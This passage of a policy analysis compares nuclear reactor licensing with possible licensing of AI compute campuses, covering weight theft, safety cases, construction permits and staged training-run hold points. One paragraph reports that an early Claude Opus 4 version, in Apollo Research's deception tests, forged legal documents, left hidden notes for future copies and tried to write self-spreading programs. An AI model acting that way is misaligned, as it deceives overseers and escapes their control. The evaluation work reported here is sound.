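The dangerous material, a model's weights, can also leave the facility without anyone noticing. A model with a trillion weights stored at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which a thief with a connection of 10 gigabits per second could copy in about 27 minutes. Because copying leaves the original in place, an inspector would find no shortage like the one left by stolen uranium. *We have started losing control of AI* (Lovely, 2026) includes a prediction that some future AI agents will have no single location where a person could switch them off. A safety analysis of one building would be little help in assessing such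 agents.

A reactor designer can also calculate the amount of radioactive material in advance from the planned power level, but AI developers discover many capabilities only after training. Anthropic's Mythos model quickly found serious flaws in some of the world's most secure computer systems, according to Lovely. Before the model was trained, a safety analyst could have listed hacking as a possible danger but could not have predicted how good the model would be at it.

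The biggest obstacle is the lack of accident frequencies. No industry could establish a rate as low as the NRC's benchmark by waiting for accidents. To show with 95 percent confidence that an accident happens less than once in 10,000 years, a regulator would need about 30,000 years of operation without one. A hundred compute facilities would take 300 years to accumulate that much operation. Nuclear analysts get around this by breaking an accident down into events that happen often enough to count, such as a diesel generator failing to start. AI developers do not yet know how to divide a model's behavior into parts with stable failure rates, and they replace their models every few months.

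Testing gives only limited assurance that a model is safe. If a model behaves safely in 10,000 independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, which would mean 300,000 failures a day at a billion daily requests. This estimate also assumes that the tests resemble real use, but attackers look for requests that the testers never tried. Combined safeguards, like the diesel generators, can fail for a shared reason. If a model's training and a separate filter each miss 1 percent of dangerous requests, together they miss only 1 in 10,000, provided that their failures are unrelated, but one cleverly worded request may get past both.

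### What AI developers publish instead

Leading developers publish safety frameworks that set out the capabilities they consider dangerous and the precautions they will take if a model reaches them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A model with "High" capability needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have comparable policies. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, required the largest developers to publish such frameworks from January 2026.

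Developers apply these frameworks to particular models and report their test results in system cards. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes a serious fault that testing found before release. Apollo Research, an outside organization that tests models for deception, examined an early version. In staged scenarios, the model forged legal documents, left hidden notes for later copies of itself and tried to write self-spreading programs. Apollo advised Anthropic not to release that version, even for internal use. Anthropic trained the model further and released a later version.

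The case shows that testing can keep a faulty model from being released, much as it can keep a faulty component out of a reactor. Apollo designed the scenarios to provoke deception, so the results do not show how often the released model would misbehave in ordinary use. Anthropic alone decided to release the later version, whereas the NRC decides whether a reactor may start.

Anthropic's treatment of weapons risks was closer to the conservative analysis of a reactor. The company could not rule out that Opus 4 would significantly help someone trying to make a biological or chemical weapon, so it applied stricter protections as a precaution. These include a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. On the example campus, a limit of 10 megabits per second would mean that stealing the two-terabyte file took about 18 days instead of 27 minutes. An engineer can measure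 how much this barrier slows a theft without knowing how often thieves will attack.

A safety case would be the closest counterpart to the safety analysis report, because it has to connect the evidence to a conclusion. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes four arguments a developer could make: that the model is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, that the model is trustworthy, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. The argument from incapability is the easiest to test, but it becomes harder to make as models improve. Most safety cases published by the end of 2025 were templates or partial sketches. They also covered models rather than facilities, so a regulator could not use them to determine which company on a shared campus could stop a computing job.

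### Whether to demand quantified proof

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thinks AI developers should have to prove quantitatively that their systems are safe. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), he takes one in ten million as the acceptable yearly chance of a nuclear meltdown. Human extinction would be far worse, so he puts its acceptable chance between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concludes that current AI is 100,000 to a million times too dangerous.

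These figures are rough. The article also reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25 and 10 percent, which would make the gap at least ten millionfold. But those are personal opinions about the future as a whole, while a meltdown frequency is a rate per year. Koch's *The men who made AI think it might kill us all* gives Russell's meltdown figure as one in a million, and the NRC's benchmark for core damage allows a rate a hundred times higher. These discrepancies don't affect Russell's main point. NDTV's *Chernobyl-Scale Disaster Warning In AI Pioneer Stuart Russell's Note To World* reports that he wants governments to set an acceptable level for each kind of harm and developers to show that they meet it.

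Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, also wants AI safety to be as rigorous as nuclear safety, but for different reasons. In *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy* (2023), she points out that nuclear regulators examine every component, down to the concrete, because small failures can combine into a disaster. For example, a minor software bug contributed to the 2003 blackout in the northeastern United States. She argues that developers who cannot control today's harms, such as discrimination and disinformation, have no technical basis for claiming they could control larger ones. She regards extinction as a hypothetical risk without scientific support.

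Khlaaf nevertheless opposes a general license for AI. AI systems consist of ordinary hardware and software, so she expects a license to cover far too much and to reserve basic technology for a privileged few. Limiting the license to the largest sites would exempt most software, but those sites belong to the richest companies.

Others doubt that anyone can yet produce the numbers Russell wants. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends that developers define acceptable levels of risk but base most decisions on what models can do, because estimates of risk are still unreliable. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) warns that nuclear comparisons inflate expectations and distract from practical rules for each sector. A numerical requirement could also do harm if developers met it by inventing precise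 figures from weak evidence.

Most of today's American reactors got their operating licenses before the NRC adopted its safety goals in 1986. Regulators relied on a list of accidents, pessimistic assumptions and multiple barriers, and quantified risk assessment came later. A compute regulator could likewise require a structured analysis now and add accident frequencies if researchers learn to measure them. *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* (Chen, 2026) reports that a former OpenAI safety lead similarly wants "layers of redundancy" and careful planning for releases of frontier models.

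Early reactor analysis had the advantage that engineers could calculate the most radioactive material a core could release. A compute regulator would need pessimistic assumptions in place of that physical limit. It could treat an untested model as at least as dangerous as the most capable model already tested, and assume that a successful thief takes all the weights. This would burden the developers of some harmless models until they had tested them, but no one would have to guess a probability.

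The NRC bases its security requirements for reactors on a description of the attackers a plant must be able to resist, including their weapons and possible help from an insider, rather than on an estimate of how often terrorists will attack. It calls this description the design basis threat. A compute regulator could write a similar description of the attackers a facility must be able to stop from stealing model weights.

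### A safety analysis for the example campus

The outline below adapts the reactor report to the example campus, with the cloud company as the license holder. The last column shows whether the company could complete each entry today.

| Entry | Reactor counterpart | Contents for the campus | Possible today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site and equipment | Plant description | Eight halls, 500,000 accelerators, 1 GW, all outside network connections | Yes |
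| Responsibilities | The licensee's organization | Who owns, operates and uses each hall, and who can stop a job | Yes |
| Workloads | Fuel and power level | Largest training run, models in use, maximum number of running copies | Partly: the operator can measure a job's size but may not know its content |
| Hazard inventory | Radioactive material in the core | Weights held on site and the tested capabilities of each model | Partly: not for models still in training |
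| Barriers | Fuel tubes, cooling system, containment | Access controls, limits on outgoing data, model safeguards, shutdown controls | Partly: engineers can measure data limits, but not the full strength of model safeguards |
| Accident list | Design basis accidents | Stolen weights, misuse by a customer, an unreported training run, a model that evades its controls | Partly: no one can show that the list is complete |
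| Attackers | Design basis threat | The skills, resources and inside help that the defenses must withstand | Yes, once the regulator defines them |
| Conservative analysis | Accident analysis with one failed component | Whether the other barriers hold if one fails | Partly: for theft, but not reliably for model behavior |
| Assumed release | Core melt and the 25-rem test | Harm if someone copies all the weights | No: no accepted unit of harm |
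| Frequencies | Probabilistic risk assessment | How often each accident would happen | No |
| Acceptable risk | Safety goals | A limit for each kind of harm | No: Congress or the regulator would have to set it |

The entries about the site and theft are the easiest to complete because they concern equipment and access, which the cloud company controls. The developer would have to supply most of the information about the models. The accident list would remain open-ended as long as the models can do many different jobs. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) lists this general-purpose character as one way AI differs from nuclear weapons, and AI differs from reactors in the same way.

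The analysis would also go out of date quickly. Under 10 CFR 50.71, a reactor company must update its final safety analysis report at least every 24 months. In that time, the example campus could finish about 316 training runs of 10²⁶ operations and re-equip four halls. The cloud company could revise the site description whenever it re-equips a hall, and keep the workloads and hazard inventory in a separate part. The developer would update that part before loading a new model or starting a run above the regulator's threshold.

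## Permission to build: reactor construction permits and data centers built in months

A reactor company submits the first version of its safety analysis report when it applies for a construction permit. Reactors take so long to build that a review of a year or two adds fairly little. Builders of AI data centers can finish a site in that time. Anyone drafting a compute license therefore has to decide whether to require permission before construction or only before operation.

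### How a company gets a construction permit

Part 50, which is in force, contains the traditional procedure. The company submits an environmental report and a preliminary safety analysis report with its application, though its design may still be incomplete. Under 10 CFR 50.35, the NRC can grant the permit if the company has described the main features of the plant, can reasonably leave the remaining details until later, and has a research program for any safety feature that still needs one. The agency must also have reasonable assurance that the company will resolve the open safety questions before construction ends.

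The company submits the final design later, when it applies for an operating license, and has to explain every change from the preliminary version. According to NRC's *Interim Staff Guidance* (2026), the company faces a more limited review before it starts building, but its design is less settled when it commits its money.

NRC staff first check whether the application is complete enough to review. If it is, they formally accept ("docket") it and set a schedule. Safety reviewers then question the company, audit its calculations and write a safety evaluation. Other staff prepare an environmental impact statement, which compares the project with the alternatives. An April 2026 final rule, the NRC's *Generic Environmental Impact Statement for Licensing of New Nuclear Reactors*, shortens the environmental review for applicants who qualify. The NRC has made some environmental findings for new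 reactors in general, so staff need not repeat them at each site. It intends to review these findings every ten years.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of independent experts, also reviews the application. The Atomic Energy Act requires this review for construction permits, but over the years the NRC gave the committee many other tasks. In November 2026 the agency issued a rule that cuts most of those tasks and focuses the committee on safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies (quoted in Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). The rule will take effect on February 1, 2027, unless significant adverse comments force the NRC to withdraw it (Gayed, *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums*, 2026).

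The Act also requires a hearing on every construction permit, even if nobody objects. In this mandatory hearing, the commissioners examine whether the staff's review was good enough. Opponents can separately ask for a contested hearing on specific objections. Until 2026, the official presiding over a mandatory hearing had to make environmental findings, a requirement the AEC adopted in 1972 after losing a lawsuit over the Calvert Cliffs plant. NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026) concluded that neither the Act nor the court had required those findings. The rule, in force since May 15, removes the requirement. The NRC expects that it can now hold the hearing earlier, so that the permit does not have to wait for it.

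If the commissioners are satisfied, they authorize the staff to issue the permit.

### What counts as construction

Under the current version of 10 CFR 50.10, a company may clear and grade land, dig the excavation, and put up roads and temporary buildings without a construction permit. To lay foundations for safety equipment before it has the permit, it needs a limited work authorization. According to World Nuclear News' *NRC issues construction permit for first Natrium plant*, TerraPower, for example, began non-nuclear work for its sodium-cooled reactor in Kemmerer, Wyoming, in June 2024. It received its permit 21 months later.

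The NRC's July 2026 proposal would allow more work before a construction permit is issued. As Power Magazine describes it, the permit requirement would cover only structures and equipment whose installation could affect a safety-significant function. A company could put permanent materials into the excavation or build the electricity-generating side of the plant before getting a permit. A general license, which grants permission by rule to everyone who meets its conditions, would also let companies start on certain "important component parts" once the NRC had docketed their application. These changes are not in force. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), which tracks the agency's schedule, gave February 26, 2027, as the publication date for the final rule.

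Data center builders have the same problem with air permits, which they need for large gas turbines. In September 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency announced plans to let builders start on the non-emitting parts of a site before they have the permit.

A compute permit would need to define construction even more carefully. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, put its first Colossus site in a disused appliance factory in Memphis, so a permit that covered only new buildings would have missed one of the largest AI clusters of 2024. Requiring a permit for every data center would include such sites, but also hundreds that store photographs and process payroll.

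A more sensible rule would define construction as installing accelerators above a certain total speed. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, used a threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second at peak for machines on a fast shared network. About 40,000 of the example campus's accelerators, roughly two thirds of one hall, would reach it. As with the training threshold, the government would have to raise the figure as chips improve.

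### Early site permits and combined licenses

An early site permit settles most questions about a location, such as its earthquake and flood risks, before a company applies to build. Under the current rules, it lasts up to 20 years and then needs renewal. The July proposal would remove the expiry date, so a company could keep an approved site "banked" indefinitely. Information that can go out of date, such as population figures, would remain settled for only 20 years unless the company updated it.

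Such a permit would do less for a compute facility, because a data center's location has little effect on what its models can do. A regulator could still approve a site's fences, entrances and network connections in advance, so the owner would have one less approval to wait for when it decided to build.

The alternative is a combined license under Part 52, which requires the company to submit its final design before building. This gives investors more certainty than a construction permit, but it would work badly for a data center if the "final design" included the accelerators. Epoch AI estimates that AI hardware becomes about 40 percent more efficient each year, which would be a gain of roughly 66 percent during an 18-month review, so the owner would want newer chips by the time the license was issued. A compute license that approved a design before construction would have to specify the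 security features but leave the choice of chips open.

### How long reactor reviews take

The table gives the time from application to decision for several recent projects.

| Project | Approval | Application | Decision | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vogtle site, Georgia | Early site permit | August 2006 | August 2009 | 3 years |
| Vogtle 3 and 4, Georgia | Combined licenses | March 2008 | February 2012 | Almost 4 years |
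| Hermes, Tennessee | Construction permit | September 2021 | December 2023 | A little over 2 years |
| Hermes 2, Tennessee | Construction permits | July 2023 | November 2024 | 16 months |
| Kemmerer, Wyoming | Construction permit | March 2024 | March 2026 | 2 years |

Hermes is a small test reactor that Kairos Power is building in Oak Ridge. Hermes 2 is a pair of similar reactors next to it, and the NRC staff could reuse much of their earlier work on Hermes. Vogtle had an approved site and used a standard design, the AP1000, but its licenses still took almost four years. The designer was revising the AP1000 at the time, and the NRC did not approve the changes until December 2011.

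The Kemmerer review is the best guide to what the NRC can do today with a large, unfamiliar design. The NRC (2026) announced that its staff had finished the technical review in less than 18 months. The whole process took longer, though news reports often give that figure for it. The staff first took two months to accept the application, and the commissioners authorized the permit on March 4, 2026, about three months after the staff issued their safety evaluation. The staff issued the permit five days later. TerraPower had also spent years discussing its plans with the agency before it applied, according to ANS's *NRC approves TerraPower construction permit*.

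Even so, the NRC finished ahead of its original 27-month schedule, which had a target of August 2026. The agency credits a dedicated core team and extensive audits, which saved about nine months according to Power Magazine. TerraPower's *NRC Approves the Natrium® Reactor Construction Permit* also credits the completeness of the company's application, support from Congress, and President Trump's executive orders.

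In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC, through Executive Order 14300, to decide within 18 months on any application to build and operate a new reactor. Of the projects in the table, only Hermes 2 took less time than that, and its reactors were close copies of one the NRC had just reviewed.

### How long AI data centers take

Construction times for the largest AI sites are hard to compare because companies separately announce when work starts, when computing begins and when the last building is finished. The dates below come from company announcements, local records and Epoch AI's estimates.

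| Site | Construction | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, Memphis | xAI had 100,000 GPUs running by September 2024, after what it says were 122 days of work | Gas turbines carried much of the load until a new substation opened in May 2025 |
| Stargate, Abilene | Work began in June 2024, the first racks arrived in June 2025, and Epoch AI projected completion in the third quarter of 2026 | Grid connection and gas turbines on site |
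| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon turned farmland into a working site between 2024 and October 2025 | Local utility |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | xAI bought a warehouse in March 2025 and had about 946 megawatts of IT power by November 2026 | Gas turbines, many of them across the state line in Mississippi |

xAI saved time at the Colossus sites because it did not have to construct the main building. Abilene and New Carlisle are better comparisons for the example campus. At both, the first computing capacity came online about a year after serious construction began, and the rest followed in stages.

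Connecting a data center to the grid can take much longer than building it. Dominion Energy, the main utility in northern Virginia's data center district, said in 2024 that large new customers might wait up to seven years for a connection. A company facing that wait could complete an 18-month permit review with no added delay if it applied when it joined the queue. xAI avoided most of the wait by bringing in its own turbines, and several Stargate sites are doing the same. A construction permit would therefore cause the longest delays at sites with their own generators, which are also the sites officials would have the least warning about.

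### The example campus on a calendar

The example campus takes 12 months to build. Suppose its owner applies for a permit on the day the builders could otherwise start. If the builders have to wait for an 18-month review, the campus opens in month 30 instead of month 12.

An 18-month delay is 3.75 percent of a reactor's first forty-year license, but 37.5 percent of the four years that the campus's accelerators will last. The owner would order the chips later, so it would not lose that much of their use, but it would fall behind the rest of the industry. The power of the largest single site has been doubling every ten months. At that rate, it would grow to about three and a half times its starting level during the delay.

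The delay would be smaller if the owner could put up the buildings during the review and had to wait for approval only before installing the accelerators. On the 12-month schedule, builders finish the last roof in month 7, and the equipment takes another five months. The table shows the month in which the campus would open under each arrangement.

| Length of review | No work before approval | Buildings allowed before approval |
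|---|---|---|
| 1 month | Month 13 | Month 12 |
| 6 months | Month 18 | Month 12 |
| 12 months | Month 24 | Month 17 |
| 16 months (as at Hermes 2) | Month 28 | Month 21 |
| 18 months | Month 30 | Month 23 |
| 24 months (as at Kemmerer) | Month 36 | Month 29 |

With the narrower definition of construction, any review of seven months or less would cost the owner no time. The NRC has not decided on a commercial power reactor that quickly in decades. (The AEC took about seven months to approve the Power Reactor Development Company's permit in 1956.)

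### Part 57 and faster kinds of permission

The NRC has proposed a much quicker procedure for very small reactors. The law firm Orrick points out in *NRC Proposes New Framework to Enable High-Volume Microreactor Deployment* (2026) that the existing rules were written for large, one-off reactors built on site. Microreactors would instead be built in large numbers in factories, and some would fit in a few shipping containers. The NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026) would create a new Part 57 for them and other reactors with similarly low risks.

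A company could apply for the construction permit and operating license together if it submitted its final design and complete operating programs at the start. The NRC would then carry out one safety review and might hold one contested hearing. It expects to issue an operating license 6 to 12 months after accepting an application if the staff need no further information, the company builds on time and any hearing goes quickly. For a design the NRC has approved in an earlier case, a general license would let a company begin some construction before it had a permit.

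Executive Order 14300 set a deadline of November 23, 2026, for the final rule, but the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's timeline lists it for January 26, 2027. No one has yet applied under Part 57, so the 6-to-12-month figure is a target.

Part 57 is the NRC procedure closest to what a compute regulator would need. Like microreactor developers, data center companies want to build the same design repeatedly and quickly. But the NRC can review microreactors quickly because they contain little radioactive material and rely on simple safety features, and applicants must show that their designs meet the entry criteria. A frontier campus could not show that it was low-risk, since no one knows what its future models will be able to do. A compute regulator could borrow the joint application and the reuse of earlier approvals, but would need a different justification for a short review.

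#### Advance notice with a waiting period

Under this arrangement, the owner tells the regulator what it plans to build and may go ahead after a set time unless the regulator objects. American merger law works this way. Companies planning a large merger notify the government and usually wait 30 days, but officials can extend the wait by asking for more information.

The 2023 executive order required a simpler notice. Anyone who acquired a computing cluster above the threshold had to report its location and total computing power, but the order did not impose a waiting period or give the government a right to object.

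Giving notice takes little effort, and it need not delay the project if the owner does it while still planning the site. The regulator would also learn who will use each hall and how the networks connect. Epoch AI can find a campus and estimate its power from satellite pictures, but it cannot see those details. The disadvantage is that a busy regulator may let the deadline pass without looking closely, and the owner could then build without anyone having properly reviewed the plans.

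#### Approval of a standard design

A company that plans ten similar campuses could have the regulator approve the common design once, as the NRC does when it certifies a standard reactor design. Repetition can also shorten reviews. The second Hermes review took about ten months less than the first.

The approach works only while the design stays the same. Revisions to the AP1000 delayed Vogtle's licenses, and even renewing an approval can be slow. EconoTimes' *US nuclear regulator withdraws AP1000 certification renewal rule* (2026) reported on December 4 that the NRC had withdrawn a rule to renew that design's certification after an adverse comment on a companion proposal. The NRC also offers a manufacturing license, which covers a final design and its factory production process. In July it proposed lengthening the license's maximum term from 15 to 40 years, but it has yet to issue such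 a license under Part 52.

Accelerators change too quickly for this kind of approval. The parts of a data center that protect it change more slowly, so a standard design could cover the guarded perimeter, the points where data leaves the site, and the meters that record each hall's power use. The owner could then install any chips it liked within that design.

#### A general license

A general license would set conditions in a published rule and let anyone who met them build without applying. The NRC already uses one for spent fuel. A company with a reactor license may store spent fuel on its site in steel and concrete casks if the NRC has approved the cask design, the company has checked that the cask suits the location, and it notifies the agency at least 90 days before first storing fuel there. The NRC can still inspect the casks.

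For compute, a general license would be the easiest option to administer and would treat new and established companies alike. It would also depend the most on inspectors, because no official would have looked at the site before construction began. An owner who misread or ignored the rule might finish the campus before anyone noticed.

### Would a permit to build make AI any safer?

The government would learn very little from a construction permit about whether any model is dangerous. When the owner of the example campus applied to build, it might not know which developer would rent the halls two years later, let alone what that developer's models could do, so the regulator would have to decide without any evidence about the workload. A developer that could not wait for a new campus could also train the same model on machines rented elsewhere, including abroad.

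A reactor without fuel is harmless too, but Congress still requires a permit before construction, partly because money already spent can influence a later decision. When the Supreme Court upheld the Power Reactor Development Company's permit, Justice Douglas warned in dissent that once a company had invested millions, the momentum would be on its side and not the public's. The same could happen at a frontier campus. The example campus would cost about $37 billion, based on Epoch AI's estimate of typical costs, and few officials would want to be responsible for keeping it closed.

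The argument is weaker for compute than for reactors, though, because a data center has other uses. A reactor that can't get an operating license is worth little more than its land and equipment. If the regulator refused to let a developer train a frontier model on the example campus, the owner could still rent the halls to weather forecasters, drug companies or film studios, probably at a lower price. The owner could also resell the computing hardware, which makes up about $25 billion of the campus's cost, or send it to another site. To limit the pressure from sunk costs, a regulator could check the project just before the accelerators arrive, when the owner has spent about $12 billion on buildings, power and cooling.

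The better argument for an early check is that some protections are hard to add later. If a campus has dozens of separate fiber connections, the operator cannot easily limit how much data leaves it. Inspectors may need separate power meters and locked network equipment to tell one customer's work from another's in a shared hall. Builders can include these features cheaply during construction. Once the campus is running, shutting down a hall for rewiring leaves about $3 billion of hardware idle, at a cost of about $65 million a month.

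These protections deal mainly with stolen weights and unreported training runs. They would not address a customer's misuse of a properly released model. A regulator could secure these protections without studying every campus for 18 months. It could publish the requirements, as it would for a general license, and ask the owner to give notice before construction, with a drawing that shows how the site meets them.

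A full review would make more sense for a site with an unusual design or an owner with a record of breaking the rules. The regulator could identify those cases during the notice period and let the owner continue work on the buildings during the review. Everyone else could start work immediately, knowing that the regulator would check the finished protections before the accelerators ran their first frontier workload.

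## Permission to start operating: inspections, fuel loading and staged start-up

A company that builds a reactor still needs the NRC's permission to load fuel. Under Part 50, it applies for an operating license during construction and submits its final safety analysis report. NRC staff review the completed design, and inspectors check that the builders followed it. Opponents can take their objections to a panel of administrative judges, then to the commissioners and possibly to a federal appeals court.

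The National Academies' *Laying the Foundation for New and Advanced Nuclear Reactors* (2023) warns that this second review can lead to extensive retrofits of an almost finished plant. The review can also take years. Builders completed the Seabrook reactor in New Hampshire in 1986, but the NRC did not issue its full-power license until 1990, after a dispute over emergency planning.

A combined license under Part 52 lists in advance the inspections, tests and analyses the company must complete, with an acceptance criterion for each. The company may load fuel once the NRC finds that the finished plant meets every criterion.

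Both parts are in force. The July 2026 proposal would amend them but is not final; Power Magazine counts 17 measures in it. The proposal could not abolish the finding under Part 52, because section 185b of the Atomic Energy Act requires that finding. The NRC's final rule of October 2026 concerns the evidence for a reactor's design, not the checks on the finished plant.

### How Vogtle 3 and 4 got permission

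The two new Vogtle reactors were the first to complete the Part 52 procedure. For each criterion, their operator, Southern Nuclear, sent the NRC a notice explaining how it had done the work and what the result was. NRC's *10 CFR 52.103(g) Basis Document Vogtle Electric Generating Plant, Unit 3* and *10 CFR 52.103(g) Basis Document Vogtle Electric Generating Plant, Unit 4* explain that the staff reviewed every notice but independently inspected only a sample of the work.

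| Milestone | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria in the original license | 875 | 869 |
| Criteria at the end of construction | 398 | 364 |
| Southern Nuclear reports all criteria met | July 29, 2022 | July 20, 2023 |
| NRC finding | August 3, 2022 | July 28, 2023 |
| Fuel loading | Under way by October 14, 2022 | August 17–19, 2023 |
| First sustained chain reaction | March 6, 2023 | February 14, 2024 |
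| Connection to the grid | April 1, 2023 | March 1, 2024 |
| Commercial operation | July 31, 2023 | April 29, 2024 |
| Fuel loading to commercial operation | About 9½ months | About 8½ months |

The start-up dates come from Georgia Power's *Twenty-ninth Semi-annual Vogtle Construction Monitoring Report* (2023) and its *Vogtle Unit 4 enters commercial operation* (2024), Nuclear News' *Vogtle-3 fuel load has begun* (2022) and World Nuclear News' *Grid connection for Vogtle 4*. The number of criteria fell because NRC license amendments let Southern Nuclear merge some and drop duplicates.

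Nist and Lopez-Santiago (2024), in *10 CFR Part 52 Construction Lessons-Learned Report*, emphasize that the NRC made each finding about a week after the last notice. They were assessing their own agency, but the dates support them. Although the project finished about seven years late, the NRC could decide quickly because inspectors had been checking the work for a decade. Roberts, in *Lessons Learned from Part 52 Implementation*, a presentation for Southern Nuclear, counts 143,000 NRC inspection hours at the two units by mid-2022, or roughly 70 years of full-time work for one person.

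Some criteria caused trouble because of their wording. One required a coating to have a density of at least 100 pounds per cubic foot. A batch measured 99.88, and Southern Nuclear had to write an analysis to justify using it. Another specified nitrogen for a test that would have worked just as well with compressed air, so the company needed a license amendment to change the gas. In a third case, the company thought it only had to show that the barriers against intruders were in place, while the NRC wanted proof that they worked.

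A compute regulator could use the same method for security equipment, with criteria agreed before construction. For the example campus, one criterion might limit outgoing data from the halls that hold model weights to 10 megabits per second, with a stated tolerance. Another might require the operator to be able to stop any job within five minutes. The criteria should specify the result and leave the choice of equipment to the owner, who will probably change suppliers before the campus opens.

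The paperwork would need a shorter timetable for a compute campus. Part 52 requires a company to explain, 225 days before it plans to load fuel, how it will meet each remaining criterion, so that the public has information for a possible hearing. On the example campus, 225 days is more than half the construction time.

### Why fuel loading matters and power rises in steps

Fresh uranium fuel is only slightly radioactive. The dangerous fission products form once a chain reaction begins, which at Vogtle 3 was almost five months after fuel loading started. But once the core is loaded, a mistake could start a chain reaction, which is impossible in a reactor without fuel. The NRC's last chance to check the plant before the reactor poses any nuclear hazard therefore comes just before fuel loading.

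Some equipment cannot be tested realistically until after that point. NRC's *Initial Test Programs for Water-Cooled Nuclear Power Plants* (2013) gives the examples of control rods and of valves that must close against a strong flow of steam. The company tests these while the reactor is running, starting at low power, when the core contains few fission products and faults are easier to fix.

NRC's *Combined License Vogtle Electric Generating Plant Unit 3* sets out the stages of start-up. After loading fuel and completing a first set of tests, Southern Nuclear could run the reactor at up to 5 percent of full power, or 170 megawatts of heat. If the reactor shut down from that level, its fuel would at first give off about 10 megawatts, compared with about 200 after a shutdown from full power. The next stage allowed up to 100 percent power for testing only, and the last allowed normal operation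 at full power.

Between stages, the company had to notify the NRC in writing that the tests had succeeded, but did not have to wait for a reply. The last notice, *Combined License (COL) License Condition 2.D.(5)(d) Completion of Power Ascension Tests* (Coleman, 2023), reports the result in one sentence. Unit 3 entered commercial operation three days later.

The NRC's guidance also recommends hold points at about 25, 50 and 75 percent of full power for reactors like Vogtle's. At each one, the company's own staff review the results before raising power. For the 25 percent hold, the NRC's *Power Level Plateau Data Review* (1980) directs inspectors to check that the company has explained every unexpected result, prepared for the operating limits at the next level, and used its measurements to predict how the plant will behave there.

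The wait at a hold point can be short. Unit 3 reached 90 percent power on May 23, 2023, with about ten tests left before full power, according to S&P Global. It reached 100 percent six days later.

### What would count as loading fuel at a compute facility?

**Switching on a data hall** is easy to observe, but accelerators without a frontier model are like a reactor without fuel. The regulator could test the security equipment at this stage, while the machines run a harmless program.

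Starting a large training run is the closest counterpart to loading fuel. A new model's weights begin as random numbers, so it can do nothing useful or dangerous. Its capabilities build up during the run, somewhat as fission products build up in a core. A compute threshold for such runs should include the operations already used to train any model the developer starts from. Otherwise a developer could avoid the threshold by taking an existing model just below it and training that model further in a short second run.

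Reaching a dangerous capability is closer to the actual hazard, but the developer has to train a model before testing it for that capability. The capability is therefore more useful as a reason to stop at a hold point.

A model's release has a clear date, but a check at that point would come too late to prevent theft during training or harm from the developer's own use of the model.

A compute license could therefore require two approvals. The operator would need approval to open each hall for frontier work, and the developer would need approval to start a training run above the threshold. A model trained elsewhere would not go through the second approval, so its developer would have to show the model's test results before loading it.

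### The case for and against a gate at operation

Before a run starts, the regulator can learn what was unknown when the owner applied to build, such as who the developer is, how its previous model performed and whether the finished protections work. A refusal would also affect only that run, and the rest of the campus could keep operating.

The main difficulty with requiring permission for each run is how often runs begin. If the example campus waited a week for permission before each run of 10²⁶ operations, its accelerators would be idle three quarters of the time. With runs of 10²⁷ operations, they would still be idle 23 percent of the time.

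Vogtle's license suggests a partial solution. It required certain tests only at the first plant, or the first three plants, of its design. Similarly, a developer that had completed one run of 10²⁷ operations could begin others of the same size and type after giving notice. This would work less well if a new training method produced a much more capable model with the same compute, so a major change of method should require the full procedure again.

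The accelerators also serve many customers, so the operator has to be able to pause one customer's run without stopping everyone else's jobs. This is easiest if large runs have their own halls. The operator may also have trouble recognizing training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and the developer adjusts its weights to favor the better ones. Much of this work looks like ordinary inference to the operator, so the regulator would depend on the developer to declare it and on audits to catch false declarations.

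### A staged start for the example campus

Suppose the halls have passed their security tests and a developer rents the whole campus for its first run of 10²⁷ operations. The table sets three hold points during the run and one at the end. Each hold point comes at a multiple of the compute used by the previous one, because a model's performance tends to improve with each multiplication of compute. Equal steps of 25 percent, as at a reactor, would put the first hold at 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations, when the model might already be quite capable.

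| Hold point (operations) | Share of the run | Training time so far | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 1% | 5.6 hours | The operator's meters match the developer's count of operations, and a stop command halts the run |
| 10²⁶ | 10% | 2.3 days | The developer tests a saved copy for hacking and weapons skills and compares the results with its forecast |
| 3 × 10²⁶ | 30% | 6.9 days | Outside testers repeat the tests, and the developer forecasts the finished model's abilities |
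| 10²⁷ | 100% | 23.1 days | Full testing before anyone uses the model or moves its weights off the campus |

The run should continue past the third hold only if the campus's protections are strong enough for the model that the forecast predicts. This copies the NRC's requirement to predict the plant's behavior at the next power level, but such predictions are less reliable for AI. OpenAI predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with no more than a thousandth of its compute, but particular skills, such as finding security flaws, are harder to predict.

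Tests of an unfinished model may also underestimate what the finished model can do. Developers usually improve a model near the end of a run by making smaller adjustments to its weights, and then train it further to follow instructions. The testers would need to put the saved copy through a brief version of both steps before testing it.

#### What a one-week hold would cost

If an accelerator rents for $3 an hour, leaving all 500,000 idle for a week (168 hours) loses 500,000 × 168 × $3, or $252 million, in rent. Leaving a single hall idle for a week loses $31.5 million. The whole run takes about 556 hours and costs $833 million at the same price, so a week-long hold on all the accelerators adds 30 percent to the cost. A week at each of the first three hold points would add $756 million and extend the run from 23 days to 44.

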